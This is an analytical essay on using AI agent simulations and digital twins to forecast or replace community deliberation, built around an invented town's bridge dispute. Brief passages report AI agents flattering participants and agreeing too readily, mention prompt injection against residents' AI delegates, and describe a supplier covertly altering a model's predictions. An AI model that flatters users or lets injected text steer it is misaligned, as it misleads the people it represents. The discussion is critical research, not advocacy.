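This undermines one of the more attractive uses of simulation. Suppose the town's organisers want to know whether seating farmers with commuters would lead to more agreement than seating them separately. They could simulate both plans a hundred times for very little money. But if the agents would have reached the same conclusions alone, the organisers would learn almost nothing about the seating from the comparison.

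### Rerunning the Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues could test this more directly using South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, because the organisers had surveyed the same panel several times and released the individual answers from the first survey. They built 498 agents from those records, giving each a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated in groups of six.

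The table shows the percentage of those who chose a side who wanted to resume construction of the reactors. In the last column, the agents were told before debating which side their real counterparts had chosen in the first survey.

| | First survey | After briefing | After discussion | After discussion, with real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
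| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 52.8 |

The real panel ended with 59% in favour of resuming construction. After the ordinary debate, all six models produced a majority against it, so a government that trusted any of them would have expected the opposite recommendation. The models were off by between 10 and 29 points, whereas assuming that the first survey's result would hold would have been off by about two.

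Telling the agents their respondents' real first answers moved five of the six models above 50%. This was mostly because agents stayed on the side they had been told to support, so the improvement came from the survey rather than from a better simulation of the discussion. The method also requires surveying the people whose views the simulation is supposed to predict.

The briefing also had the wrong effect. The real panel's support rose slightly after its members studied the issue, but the two short summaries reduced support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. The case against the reactors may have swayed the agents more than it swayed the panel, or the summaries may have differed too much from the panel's materials.

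Another experiment helps explain why discussion added so little. Jang and colleagues gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. With no source named, 75% of the main model's agents switched sides. That fell to 18% when the argument was attributed to another participant and rose to 93% when it was labelled as the agent's own previous statement. All six models were less persuaded by an argument attributed to another participant than by the same argument with no source. Among residents, knowing the source can make an argument more persuasive, as when a farmer's account of the harvest changes a neighbour's mind partly because it comes from the farmer.

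The models could state the real poll's outcome when asked directly. That information doesn't seem to have distorted the results, because replacing the plant's name with a made-up one brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

### A measure of reasoning together

The Deliberative Reason Index offers a way to judge a deliberation other than by its final vote. Before and after the discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as "every farm needs a usable route", and rank several policy options. The index measures whether people who rate the considerations similarly also rank the options similarly, which is the idea behind inter-subjective rationality.

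For each pair of participants, researchers calculate two correlations. One, *c*, compares how the two people rated the considerations, and the other, *p*, compares how they ranked the options. Both run from 1, for the same order, to −1, for the reverse order. With *n* pairs, the formula is:

DRI = 1 − (2/*n*) × the sum of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs

Suppose a centre resident, a commuter and a farmer consider five options for the bridge, with these results:

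| Pair | Considerations (*c*) | Options (*p*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre resident and commuter | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Centre resident and farmer | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Commuter and farmer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 1.0, so the index is 1 − (2/3) × 1.0, or 0.33. The centre resident and the farmer disagree about nearly everything, but they lower the index only a little because their different preferences mostly follow from their different concerns. The centre resident and the commuter lower it more. They have much the same concerns but rank the options very differently, perhaps because one of them has misunderstood what a permit would do. If the discussion cleared up the misunderstanding and halved their gap to 0.3, the index would rise to 0.53, even if nobody agreed on what to do about the bridge.

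Three people who gave identical answers to everything would score a perfect 1 without talking to each other. A high score therefore means little unless the group started with real differences, and it doesn't show whether the considerations on the list were the right ones.

### AI groups on twelve assembly topics

Flechtner used the index to compare groups of five AI agents with people who had attended real citizens' assemblies on twelve topics, from climate policy to health care. The experiment had 1,980 runs with models from five developers. In 660 runs, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion, which showed how much their answers varied without it. In the other 1,320, they discussed the topic for two rounds between the two surveys.

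Software that rates discussion quality from 0 to 4, on criteria such as justification and respect, gave the agents an average of 2.94. This was close to the 2.98 scored by participants in Europolis, a European deliberative poll.

The agents' reasoning improved much less than people's. When their instructions spelled out how to deliberate, the index rose by about 0.03 more than it did without a discussion, compared with an average rise of about 0.10 in the human assemblies. The uncertainty range for the AI figure barely includes zero. With a simpler instruction to "deliberate", the agents showed no reliable improvement.

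The results behind these averages varied widely by topic. The biggest gain, about 0.24, came on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, which suggests that agents may be somewhat useful for concrete local problems. The index fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, two topics on which people disagree more about values. The invented town's bridge raises both kinds of question. Agents might do better at working out how permits would affect traffic than at deciding how much inconvenience a farm family should bear. With only twelve topics, though, this pattern is tentative.

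The AI groups also had little disagreement to reconcile. Flechtner found that the average distance between members' survey answers was 18.8 for people before they deliberated and about 6.5 for the agents. Using a different developer's model for each agent raised the figure only to about 9.5. People's answers moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents' moved slightly further apart. In the transcripts, agents seldom defended incompatible positions and tended to elaborate different parts of a position they already shared.

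In a pilot, Flechtner tried to supply the missing disagreement by sorting real participants' answers into five viewpoints for each of three topics. A model wrote a description of each viewpoint, covering opinions and priorities but not age, sex or occupation. Each of the five agents in a group then adopted one of these viewpoints. In 60 discussions, the starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the reasoning index did not improve.

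The agents' agreement on considerations rose, but their agreement on policies stayed about the same. When people deliberated on the same topics, their agreement had risen on both, and more so on policies. Flechtner takes this as a sign that the agents adjusted their values to fit their policies, whereas people do the reverse. That may be reading too much into a small pilot. The agents were also instructed to adopt their viewpoint consistently, which gave them a reason to stick to their policies whatever was said.

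### How far the negative results reach

Both sets of experiments leave room for better simulations. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, the step-by-step work that many current systems do before answering. Flechtner included reasoning models, but their developers have since replaced the versions tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The Shin-Kori agents had five facts about the people they represented. They read two summaries of a few sentences each and spoke three times, whereas the real panel studied for weeks and then met for three days with experts and moderators.

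Newer models won't necessarily fix the problem. In the persona survey, GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini, which was off by 30 points. Better information about each person seems more promising, given how much people's own words improved the trained delegates. But a council that had interviewed hundreds of residents at length would already know much of what it wanted to learn from a simulation.

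The main arguments for simulation are that it is cheaper and faster than a human assembly. An assembly like Snohomish County's takes weeks and has to pay its members, while agents can produce a full discussion in minutes. In an emergency, such as a flood that makes the bridge unsafe, a council may have to decide before it can convene anyone. A small town may never be able to afford an assembly, so without a simulation it might realistically have no deliberation at all, or only an ordinary hearing with skewed attendance. Organisers can also rerun a simulation with different briefing papers, which they can't do with a real assembly. Most advocates want simulations to supplement human deliberation and leave the decision to people.

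These are good reasons to rehearse with agents. A trainee facilitator could practise calming an argument between a simulated farmer and a simulated commuter, even if the real town had a different mix of opinions. An organiser could use a trial run to spot a confusing question. But low cost doesn't make a forecast accurate, and a council in a hurry would learn more by phoning 20 people across the river. In the Shin-Kori test, a quick answer would have misled the government.

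### Raising arguments that nobody has made

Agents that predict opinion poorly can still raise points that people in the room have missed. A warning that landlords might control the farm permits is useful even if the model can't predict how many tenants would agree with it. The council can check the claim by reading the draft permit rules and calling a tenant. Jang and colleagues see raising such points as a more promising use of their agents. The number of distinct reasons the agents gave nearly doubled over the course of a debate, but the researchers had no data to test whether real people would give the same reasons.

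Fulay and Roy tried the idea with a 19-person student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and mostly cared about the environment already, so the assembly lacked staff, local businesses and people with other priorities. A tool transcribed the small-group discussions and described three people missing from them, such as a maintenance worker or the owner of a nearby shop. For each person, it listed possible objections and suggested a question they could ask the assembly's experts.

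The students agreed strongly that the tool had started discussions about missing perspectives. One said of an invented shop owner, "It's not that Tony doesn't care about climate change at all", and explained that he couldn't afford to. Two groups adopted questions that closely followed the tool's suggestions about the effect on small businesses. They rejected most of its other questions, often because these were too general or repeated what the group already had.

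Students also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions, and the experiment had no comparison group. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any shop owners or maintenance staff whether the tool had described their concerns correctly. A simple role-play exercise might have worked as well, although students at an earlier assembly found it hard to play such people convincingly.

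One delegate worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested having it list missing points without inventing people to make them. For the bridge, the tool could list "tenants may have no right to a permit" as a claim to investigate. If "Tom, a tenant farmer" makes the claim instead, some people will take it more seriously, but others may think they have heard from the tenants. And if Tom argues badly, the assembly may dismiss the tenants' case before real tenants can make it.

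*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a whole debate around missing arguments. It first lists people a policy would affect, each with a set of values. AI agents play these people, making proposals and objecting to one another's, and an agent that fails to answer an objection has to concede it. If the agents can't agree, the system reports the disagreement as a finding and explains the reasons for each position. It can then assess the proposals against several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

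This suits the bridge decision better than a system that always produces a consensus statement, but the result depends on the initial list. If the list includes "farmers" but not "tenant farmers", the later stages can't recover the tenants' objection. Nor can another agent settle an objection for the council, because the tenants are owed a reply from the people who would close the bridge. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the output as a public consultation and want experts to interpret it. They present no results showing that the system finds objections people would otherwise miss.

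AI can also help residents develop their own questions. In *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), 200 people recruited online considered a street redesign in a fictional city. The redesign was based on a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland. After studying the plan, participants talked to two AI agents. One answered factual questions and the other encouraged them to think about trade-offs and other people's perspectives.

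Many participants asked who would pay for the project. The briefing, which the researchers had modelled on official consultation documents, gave no costs or timetable. Other participants asked whether the new trees would take root and who would clear up the leaves. A planning department could learn a lot from such questions before publishing its plans, even if the people asking weren't typical of the city.

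The second agent was less successful at widening people's view. Participants often described how the street would benefit others, but usually unprompted. Only 7% or 8% named a particular beneficiary in response to the agent. Eight people complained, without being asked, that the agents agreed too readily or flattered them, and some thought the agents were promoting the project. The four participants who were completely hostile to the plan remained so. Hausladen and colleagues didn't test whether the agents could raise the concerns of absent residents, and an agent that mostly agrees with whoever is talking seems poorly suited to doing so.

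Whoever runs one of these systems also influences which arguments people see. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) accepts that a model may help someone express what they mean, as long as that person can see and contest the wording. It objects to a model using a process nobody can check to choose which arguments other people see. The town could apply this by publishing every objection the agents produce and the rule for choosing which ones the assembly discusses. The organisers could label each objection as AI-generated until a resident confirms it, then invite that resident to present it to the council in person.

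## Whether an accurate model could legitimately stand in for a community

Imagine that a company offers the invented council a model that predicts how each of the 12,000 adults would vote on closing the bridge. In years of testing, it has never been wrong about anyone. It predicts 6,480 votes for closure and 5,520 against, so the council cancels its planned referendum and closes the bridge on Monday.

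Many residents would be angry, including some who wanted the closure. The council's numbers would be right, so the residents would have to object on other grounds.

### The case for skipping the vote

An advocate of the model could argue as follows:

1. A vote on the bridge is worth holding because it finds out what each resident wants and gives everyone equal weight.
2. The model finds out the same thing and gives everyone the same weight.
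3. If two procedures do everything that matters equally well, the council may use the cheaper one.
4. So the council may use the model.

The model might improve on the referendum, because it counts people who would have stayed at home. If half of the centre residents and commuters voted but 90% of the farm families did, closure could lose by 3,480 votes to 3,240 even though 54% of the town wants it. Turnout carries some information, since the farm families vote more because they have more to lose, but some people who miss the vote, such as a parent who couldn't find a babysitter, haven't chosen to leave the decision to others.

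Councils also hold few referendums. The usual alternative is a hearing with skewed attendance, like those around Boston, or no consultation at all.

Giving people more chances to vote doesn't solve this by itself. Madrid lets residents propose and vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, but Hidalgo reports in *Augmented Democracy* that only a few proposals ever get more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that invites citizens to vote on bills before the senate has run for over a decade and attracts only a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concludes that people lack time and attention, which software could supply.

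Elected representatives also predict and interpret what people want. Gudiño-Rosero describes parties as offering bundles of policies, none of which may suit a particular voter. A councillor who backs closure because "my voters want it" may be relying on a few emails and a conversation in a shop. If that guess can justify a vote, a correct prediction seems at least as good a justification.

People may also want a delegate. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) compares an AI delegate to a lawyer, who has expertise the client lacks but works for the client. A farmer who can't follow forty council votes a year might sensibly prefer an accurate delegate to having no say.

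Hélène Landemore's work offers a different argument, based on the quality of decisions. Flechtner cites Landemore among those who hope AI could extend the quality of small-group deliberation to the wider public. This supports systems that help more people take part, but not a model that lets them skip deliberation. In Landemore's argument, better decisions come from people working on a problem together, and even a perfect list of their votes wouldn't include an idea like the closure that lifts at harvest time.

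### What the proposals would replace

Under Hidalgo's proposal, augmented democracy, each citizen would train a digital twin, software that predicts how they would vote on bills before parliament. Citizens would volunteer data, such as survey answers and reading and shopping habits, and could withdraw it at any time. They would correct the twin when it was wrong and choose its algorithm from an open marketplace.

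Hidalgo proposes only unofficial, non-binding experiments. Each twin's votes would be private, and the published totals would give people something to discuss. If 30% of twins supported a bill, 25% opposed it and 45% abstained, its authors would need to rewrite it.

Hidalgo also argues that augmented democracy needn't differ much from the present system. If everyone's twin copied the votes of their elected representative, "we recover exactly our present-day democracy". The votes would be the same, but a representative can also question a minister, explain a vote to an angry constituent and lose the next election. The two systems could therefore produce identical decisions without having the same claim to be obeyed.

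Lavi goes further and would have the delegates' votes make law. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their delegates and step in on particular matters. A constitution that is hard to change would protect certain values from sudden swings in opinion. Swissinfo reports that a Swiss economics professor is also exploring whether twins acting as citizens could support an entirely new democratic system.

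Others want digital twins only for research. In engineering, a digital twin is a model of a physical object that is kept up to date with sensor data. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, propose modelling a community in this way to test rules for deliberation. For instance, researchers could compare ways of recruiting a citizens' assembly and see which ones leave minorities underrepresented because too many decline the invitation. Real assemblies are harder to experiment on because organisers can't redesign them halfway through, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

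Novelli and colleagues say they don't want to replace real communities. They would first check a twin by having it reproduce a past event. The Shin-Kori test was such a check, and the agents failed it.

### Permission and removal

A councillor who guesses what voters want has still been elected and can be voted out at the next election. If anyone who exercises political power needs the same permission from voters and must be as easy to remove, a model of the community's values lacks authority, however accurate it is.

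The town could fix much of this. Residents could vote to use the model for two years, and a petition with 1,000 signatures could force a vote on dropping it. The farm families might vote against adopting it and lose, but they might also have voted against the current council. A system of personal delegates, like the one in *Habermolt*, could go further by asking each resident separately.

Individual consent conflicts with predicting everyone's vote, though. If all 1,800 members of the farm families refuse to provide data, the council must either leave them out or predict their votes without permission. Leaving them out would raise support for closure from 54% to 64%, with the remaining votes split 6,480 to 3,720. The people most worried about the result are also likely to be the most suspicious of the system.

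A model that predicts every vote would also threaten the secret ballot. A landlord with access to it could look up which tenants opposed the farm permits. Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to protect their digital systems, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. She adds that anonymity may become unnecessary once power is widely distributed. But the landlord would still own the tenants' fields even if votes were distributed more widely.

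### What people would think after hearing the farmers

The model predicts how residents would vote on Monday, when most of them haven't heard that the bridge is the farm families' only route. This gives opponents another argument:

1. The town should decide on the basis of what residents think once they have heard from the people affected.
2. A prediction of their present votes doesn't provide that.
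3. A prediction of their votes after a discussion might provide it, but the only way to check it is to hold the discussion.
4. Once the town has held the discussion, it no longer needs the prediction.

The company could reply that doctors compare a blood test with surgical findings in some patients, then trust it in others without surgery. Similarly, the company could test its model in towns that did hold discussions.

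This is a good reply, but testing the model this way would take many discussions. A model that was wrong a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of predicting ten towns in a row correctly. To be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 5%, the company would need 59 correct predictions in a row. The towns would also have to resemble this one in ways that matter, and few towns have farms that depend on one bridge.

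A discussion may also have no single outcome to predict. Residents might reach one conclusion if the tenant speaks early and another if the tenant has to leave before the end. A perfect model might predict that closure would pass in 70 of 100 possible discussions, and somebody would have to decide what to do with that figure.

Suppose the council has a perfect prediction that 700 centre residents would change sides after a discussion, so closing the bridge would lose by 6,220 to 5,780. The council therefore keeps the bridge open. But the discussion never happened, so 6,480 people still want the bridge closed, and they have lost because the council counted 700 changes of mind that didn't occur. The council could publish the arguments that would have persuaded the 700, but that would start the discussion it had tried to avoid.

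### An objection that nobody has made

With a perfect model, the council could predict that a farmer would stand up at a hearing and ask how the harvest will get out. It would then have all the information in the objection, but nobody would have asked the council anything.

Opponents of the model can argue that some acts change what people owe one another, and that predicting such an act doesn't have the same effect. For example, correctly predicting that your neighbour would lend you a car doesn't give you permission to take it. If objecting is an act of this kind, then replacing objections with predictions removes the duties that objecting would create, even when no information is lost.

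The council could respond by requiring itself to answer every predicted objection in public. This could help the tenants, who may be afraid to criticise their landlords at a hearing. It would also improve on many existing consultations, in which people never get a reply.

The rule would still leave the farmers with less control than they have now. A farmer who objects in person can reject the council's answer, accept a compromise, bring the neighbours next time or drop the matter. The model could predict these choices too, but the farmer would not have made any of them. The council owes the farmer an answer at a hearing, whereas under the rule it would be answering to follow a procedure that it had adopted and could repeal.

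### When deference is blind

The philosopher Cristina Lafont criticises what she calls shortcuts, proposals that make democracy easier by bypassing public debate. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of her book, summarises three of them: deferring to majorities, to experts or to randomly selected citizens. Each would require people to obey decisions they had no part in forming.

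*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) calls deference blind when you have no reason to expect the other party to decide as you would if you had the relevant information and had thought about the matter. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about the issue and picks a representative with similar values does not.

By this definition, a farmer who uses a delegate known to be accurate isn't deferring blindly, because the delegate's record is an excellent reason to expect it to vote as the farmer would. Lafont doesn't object to delegation as such, so critics can't cite her against all AI delegates. But matching the farmer's present opinion isn't enough, because her definition refers to what the farmer would choose after reflection. The farmer would also be deferring blindly if they picked the delegate only because it was likely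 to make the right decision, since that decision might go against everything the farmer values.

The town's collective decision is harder to defend. The farm families have every reason to expect it to go against them. An ordinary referendum would have the same result, and Lafont thinks deferring to a majority just because it is a majority is also blind. She asks the majority to take the minority's concerns seriously and answer them with arguments.

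People who make a political decision force it on others who have an equal right to make the law, so they owe those others reasons, even when sure the others are wrong. This differs from science, where people can ignore a view they think has been disproved. The model's total doesn't provide the farm families with any reasons.

Residents' permission doesn't make an accurate model a legitimate stand-in for them. Lafont argues that citizens who freely hand every decision to a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can take the power back later. In her view, people must know the reasons for a decision to accept it as their own, because different reasons commit them to different things. If a town closes a bridge because of accidents, residents should presumably support closing other dangerous roads, but closing it because most people like quiet streets need not affect any other road.

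Lafont's critics doubt that democracies can meet such a demanding standard. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, points out that people can reasonably take account of others' judgements in many ways when making their own. A resident could use the model's forecast in one of these ways, as people already do with polls. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* notes that citizens are often ignorant of politics and seem to decide on slim grounds. That makes full participation look less realistic, but it also makes an accurate model less valuable, because it would reproduce those poorly grounded votes.

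### Who controls the model

The company's record covers past predictions, but the company could alter the model before it makes the next one. Switching 481 predictions, 4% of the total, from closing the bridge to keeping it open would reverse the result. Someone stealing that many votes in a referendum would have to get past observers from both sides, while an unnoticed software update might be enough to change the model's predictions. So whoever can change the model has power over the town that the town hasn't authorized them to use.

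Outsiders might gain the same power through prompt injection, in which someone writes text designed to change a model's behaviour. Gudiño-Rosero also studied this as a way to amplify or suppress opinions in an AI-run deliberation. A resident who learned how a delegate reads its user's messages might use prompt injection against a neighbour.

Elections also depend on suppliers, and the town could borrow some of the protections they use. If 4% of the predictions were wrong, asking 74 randomly chosen residents to check the predictions made about them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Hidalgo would also let each person choose where their data is stored, as people choose an email provider, so that no company held everyone's data. Such decentralised systems are harder to update and improve, however.

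Checks like these wouldn't catch someone who steered the result by choosing the question. Even a perfect model would reproduce the cycle between an open bridge, a permit and full closure, so whoever set the order of the votes could still pick the winner. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly to the hope, which it traces partly to Landemore, that small assemblies and AI can improve representation. It calls the idea of removing power relations from democracy attractive but implausible.

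Lavi considers power the most pressing difficulty for her proposal. Introducing it would take a strong central authority whose leaders were willing to give up their power afterwards, and there is little historical reason to expect this. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of a much better system justifies developing the idea. But a half-finished version, in which citizens have delegates that a few people control, might be worse than having no delegates.

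### Democratic values and where models can serve them

Lazar and Manuali ask whether language-model projects work and whether they advance the democratic values that inspired them. They find the record mixed. Democracy is valuable partly for its results, such as better decisions, but they argue that some parts of the process also have value in themselves.

The bridge vote illustrates both kinds. It might produce a sensible traffic scheme, which is a good result however the town arrived at it. Residents also govern themselves together as equals by arguing and voting. If a model does this for them, they may get the same traffic scheme, but they don't govern themselves. A speech archived on SayIt compares delegating deliberation to "sending our robots to the gym to lift weights for us". On this view, the first premise of the advocate's argument is false, because finding out what people want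 is only part of what a vote is for.

Lazar and Manuali give another reason to keep language models out of formal decisions. Because people disagree deeply about values, and some have far more power and money than others, a community needs fair and transparent procedures to settle its conflicts. Someone from the losing side can watch officials count ballots, but with a language model they would have to trust tests that specialists designed and ran, even if the model were perfectly accurate.

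They are much more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise around shared concerns and hold leaders to account. In the invented town, a model could help a tenant understand the draft permit rules, find other tenants with the same problem and prepare questions for a councillor. If it made a mistake, a neighbour or the councillor could point it out before the council decided anything.

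The boundary between informing a decision and making it isn't always clear. If a council reads only a model's summary, that summary can effectively determine the decision. Informal uses can also concentrate power if everyone in town gets information from the same assistant. Still, the distinction helps the council see that a model can strengthen a tenant's argument without voting on the tenant's behalf.

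### Democracy without staged deliberation

Many of these objections assume that the model would replace something valuable, but some official deliberation has little value. Hammond (2025) argues in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* that scholars and organisers have confused a theory of legitimacy with a type of event. They try to build assemblies that resemble Habermas's "ideal speech situation", in which everyone may speak, question any claim and express their needs without coercion.

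In Hammond's reading, Habermas never meant this ideal as a blueprint. People have to assume something like it when they argue in earnest, and they can criticise what actually happens for falling short of it. Deliberative democracy is then a political culture in which citizens expect those in power to justify themselves, and challenge them in everyday talk and social movements as well as in meetings. An organised assembly may support this culture, but it can also follow its sponsor's agenda and only appear democratic. In Snohomish County, for example, facilitators kept steering members away from the topic of data centres.

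This suggests that a town can be democratic without formally discussing the bridge, which the company might find encouraging. But Hammond's standard is resistance to domination, including the hidden kind that makes an unfair arrangement seem natural. Tenants who have always needed a landlord's permission to cross a field may see nothing wrong with permits that work the same way, and an accurate model would reflect that. Talking with tenants from another valley might lead them to ask why landlords should control the permits at all.

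A town that relied on the model could also lose the habit of asking such questions. Nobody has tested this, and some people might use the time they saved to become more active. But if residents stopped discussing local decisions because the model handled them, they would have fewer considered opinions, and the model might still accurately predict the views of people who had stopped thinking about the issues.

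### Which objections a better model would meet

Lavi separates concerns that better technology would remove, such as errors and bias, from those that would remain. The remaining concerns need to be divided again, because a town can solve some of them with rules and institutions. The table also shows how far consent, a right of recall and a binding vote by residents would address each concern.

| Objection | What could meet it | Consent | Right of recall | Residents' vote |
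|---|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts people's votes wrongly | A better model | No | Only after someone notices | Yes |
| Residents haven't authorised it | Institutions | Yes, for those who consent | No | Yes, if they vote on adopting it |
| Residents can't remove it | Institutions | No | Yes | Only if removal is on the ballot |
| Its supplier can change the result | Institutions | No | Partly | Mostly |
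| It reveals how people would vote | Institutions | Partly | No | No |
| Residents haven't heard the farmers | An actual discussion | No | No | Only if discussion comes first |
| Nobody has to answer the farmers | A duty to reply to people who object | No | No | No |

Better models might also fix problems the thought experiment assumed away, such as the narrow range of views Flechtner found in groups of AI agents. A better model might predict residents' opinions after a discussion well, but the town would still need evidence from many real discussions before trusting it, and its residents still wouldn't have heard one another.

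The objections that an institution could meet are still serious in practice, because such an institution may not exist. Weinberg argues that democratic institutions cannot currently govern AI-augmented deliberation in ways that serve democracy. A small town is unlikely to have anyone who can audit a model or tell when a supplier has altered it.

The last two objections in the table hold however good the model is, but they also apply to a referendum held without public debate. If the town's choice were between such a referendum and an accurate model that residents had authorised and could remove, the case against the model would be fairly weak and would rest mainly on secrecy, the supplier's power and the value of casting one's own vote.

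A binding vote after a proper discussion answers most of the objections, but the model then no longer stands in for anyone. It provides a forecast that residents can ignore, though even a forecast could affect the result. If the council announced that closure would win by 960 votes, some farm families might not bother to vote, and some supporters might stay at home, thinking they had already won.

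## Setting conditions for use and testing whether they are met

Suppose the company returns with a smaller offer, in which its model only forecasts what residents think about local questions and the council keeps its hearings and votes. The council can test the forecasts before signing anything, provided it first decides what would count as failure.

### State the claim and fix the pass mark

The claim that a system "represents the town's values" can't be tested, because no result could contradict it. A testable claim specifies the system's role, the people it covers, the quantity being measured and the largest acceptable error, for example: "The system will forecast, to within 5 percentage points, what share of each group of residents would choose each option in a survey taken the same month." If the company later proposes using the same model to summarise letters, that is a new claim and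 needs a new test.

The acceptable error depends on how the council will use the forecast. If true support for closure is 54%, a forecast 5 points too low would wrongly show less than half in favor. If the council only wants to know whether opinion is lopsided, an error of 10 points may be fine. The council should also write down what it will do if the system passes overall but fails for one group. If the system fails for the farm families, the council should not use it for anything to do with the bridge, because those families have the most to lose.

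The council can plan for more than two outcomes. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which concerns simulated consumers, gives analysts three choices: trust the simulated answers, correct them or abandon them. For the council, correcting the forecasts would mean using them only in combination with a real survey.

The system should also beat simple forecasts that use no AI, which Chen and colleagues treat as a minimum. Such forecasts can be hard to beat. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) reports a preregistered tournament in which estimates from small samples were better with partial pooling, which borrows information between groups as MrP does, than with synthetic respondents.

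### Ask enough people in each group

If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people support closure, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 in 100 such samples give a share within that margin of the true share. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so planners normally assume that *p* is 0.5.

A sample of 400 residents has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or about 5 points either way. About 60 of the 400 would belong to farm families, and the margin for them is about 13 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require a sample of 384 farm family members. Because that is more than a fifth of the group's 1,800 members, the council can apply a standard correction for small populations and divide 384 by 1 + 383/1,800, which reduces the required sample to about 320.

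| Group | Answers | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole town (12,000) | 400 | 5 |
| Farm families (1,800), within that sample | about 60 | 13 |
| Farm families, sampled separately | about 320 | 5 |
| Tenant farmers (240), within the first sample | about 8 | 35 |
| Tenant farmers, sampled separately | about 150 | 5 |

With 60 answers, a 5-point limit would hardly test the forecast for farm families. If the group were evenly split, a perfect forecast would appear to miss by more than 5 points about 44% of the time, and a forecast that was off by 10 points would pass about 21% of the time. With 320 answers, those chances would fall to about 5% and 2%.

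A random sample of the whole town would need more than 2,100 people to include 320 from farm families. Adding 260 people from farm families across the river to the original 400, then weighting each group's answers by its share of the town's population, would be cheaper. Without the weighting, the council would estimate support for closure at about 33%, because farm families would supply nearly half the answers.

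The 13-point margin is a worst case. If all 60 members of farm families surveyed opposed closure, the council could be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the group supported it. But it can't count on such agreement when it plans the survey.

These margins account only for random sampling error, and differences in who replies can cause larger errors. If 30% of supporters and 40% of opponents answered, the survey would put support at about 47% when it was actually about 54%, however many people the council invited.

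A survey of 660 people about the bridge would also make the forecast for the bridge unnecessary, so the test is worth its cost only if the council expects to use the model on similar questions later. A town with one big dispute a year would do better to pay for the survey and skip the model.

### Record the predictions before residents answer

If the company sees the answers first, it can adjust the prompt or pick the comparison that looks best. The model's training data may also include published results. The council can prevent both problems by recording the forecasts, the exact prompt, the model version and the planned analysis before the survey begins. It should give the record to an outsider, such as a neighbouring town's auditor, and publish it only after the survey closes, since an early forecast might influence the answers.

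The record should also specify the number of runs and how to combine their results. When Jang and colleagues gave their agents the same survey again, with no discussion in between, 16% of the answers changed.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) applied these precautions to an annual survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. The researchers created a simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people in the 2025 survey, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then predicted the answers to 22 questions new in 2026. The researchers registered the predictions and the pass marks in July 2026, before the new survey of 1,161 residents began.

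The model's predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 14 of the 22 questions. Some of the other errors were large. For example, the model predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, but 37.5% had. It was good at ranking the questions by how far city and county residents differed, with a correlation of 0.88, but poor at ranking them by how far conservatives and liberals differed, with a correlation of 0.08.

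Bafna and colleagues also split the real respondents into random halves and compared the two. The halves correlated at 0.88 on the differences between city and county, but only at 0.35 on those between conservatives and liberals. Political differences on these everyday questions were so small that even a perfect model would have scored badly. A council can split its own survey respondents the same way to avoid mistaking noise in the survey for a fault in the model.

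Bafna and colleagues propose using such simulations to choose which questions to ask residents. This is much safer than using them to replace residents' answers. Few towns would have 258 earlier answers from each person to give a model anyway.

### Score each group separately

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* offers a routine for comparing groups. Its digital twins can stand for whole groups as well as individuals. The evaluator works in three steps:

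1. Give the model a group's demographic profile and its real answers to some earlier questions.
2. Have the model predict what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question.
3. Compare the predicted percentages with the group's real answers.

The framework covers accuracy for particular groups, adaptability to new information about a group, and representativeness, which means performing equally well across populations. Its pilot uses a series of consultations called Global Dialogues. Agnew, the organisation's research director, says they cover more than 70 countries. A town could use its own surveys instead.

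For instance, the council could give the model the farm families' answers about parking and buses, then have it predict their first choices for the bridge. Suppose it predicts 40% for an open bridge, 50% for the permit and 10% for full closure, but all the families prefer an open bridge. The gaps are 60, 50 and 10 points. Half their sum is 60, so 60% of the predicted answers are assigned to the wrong option.

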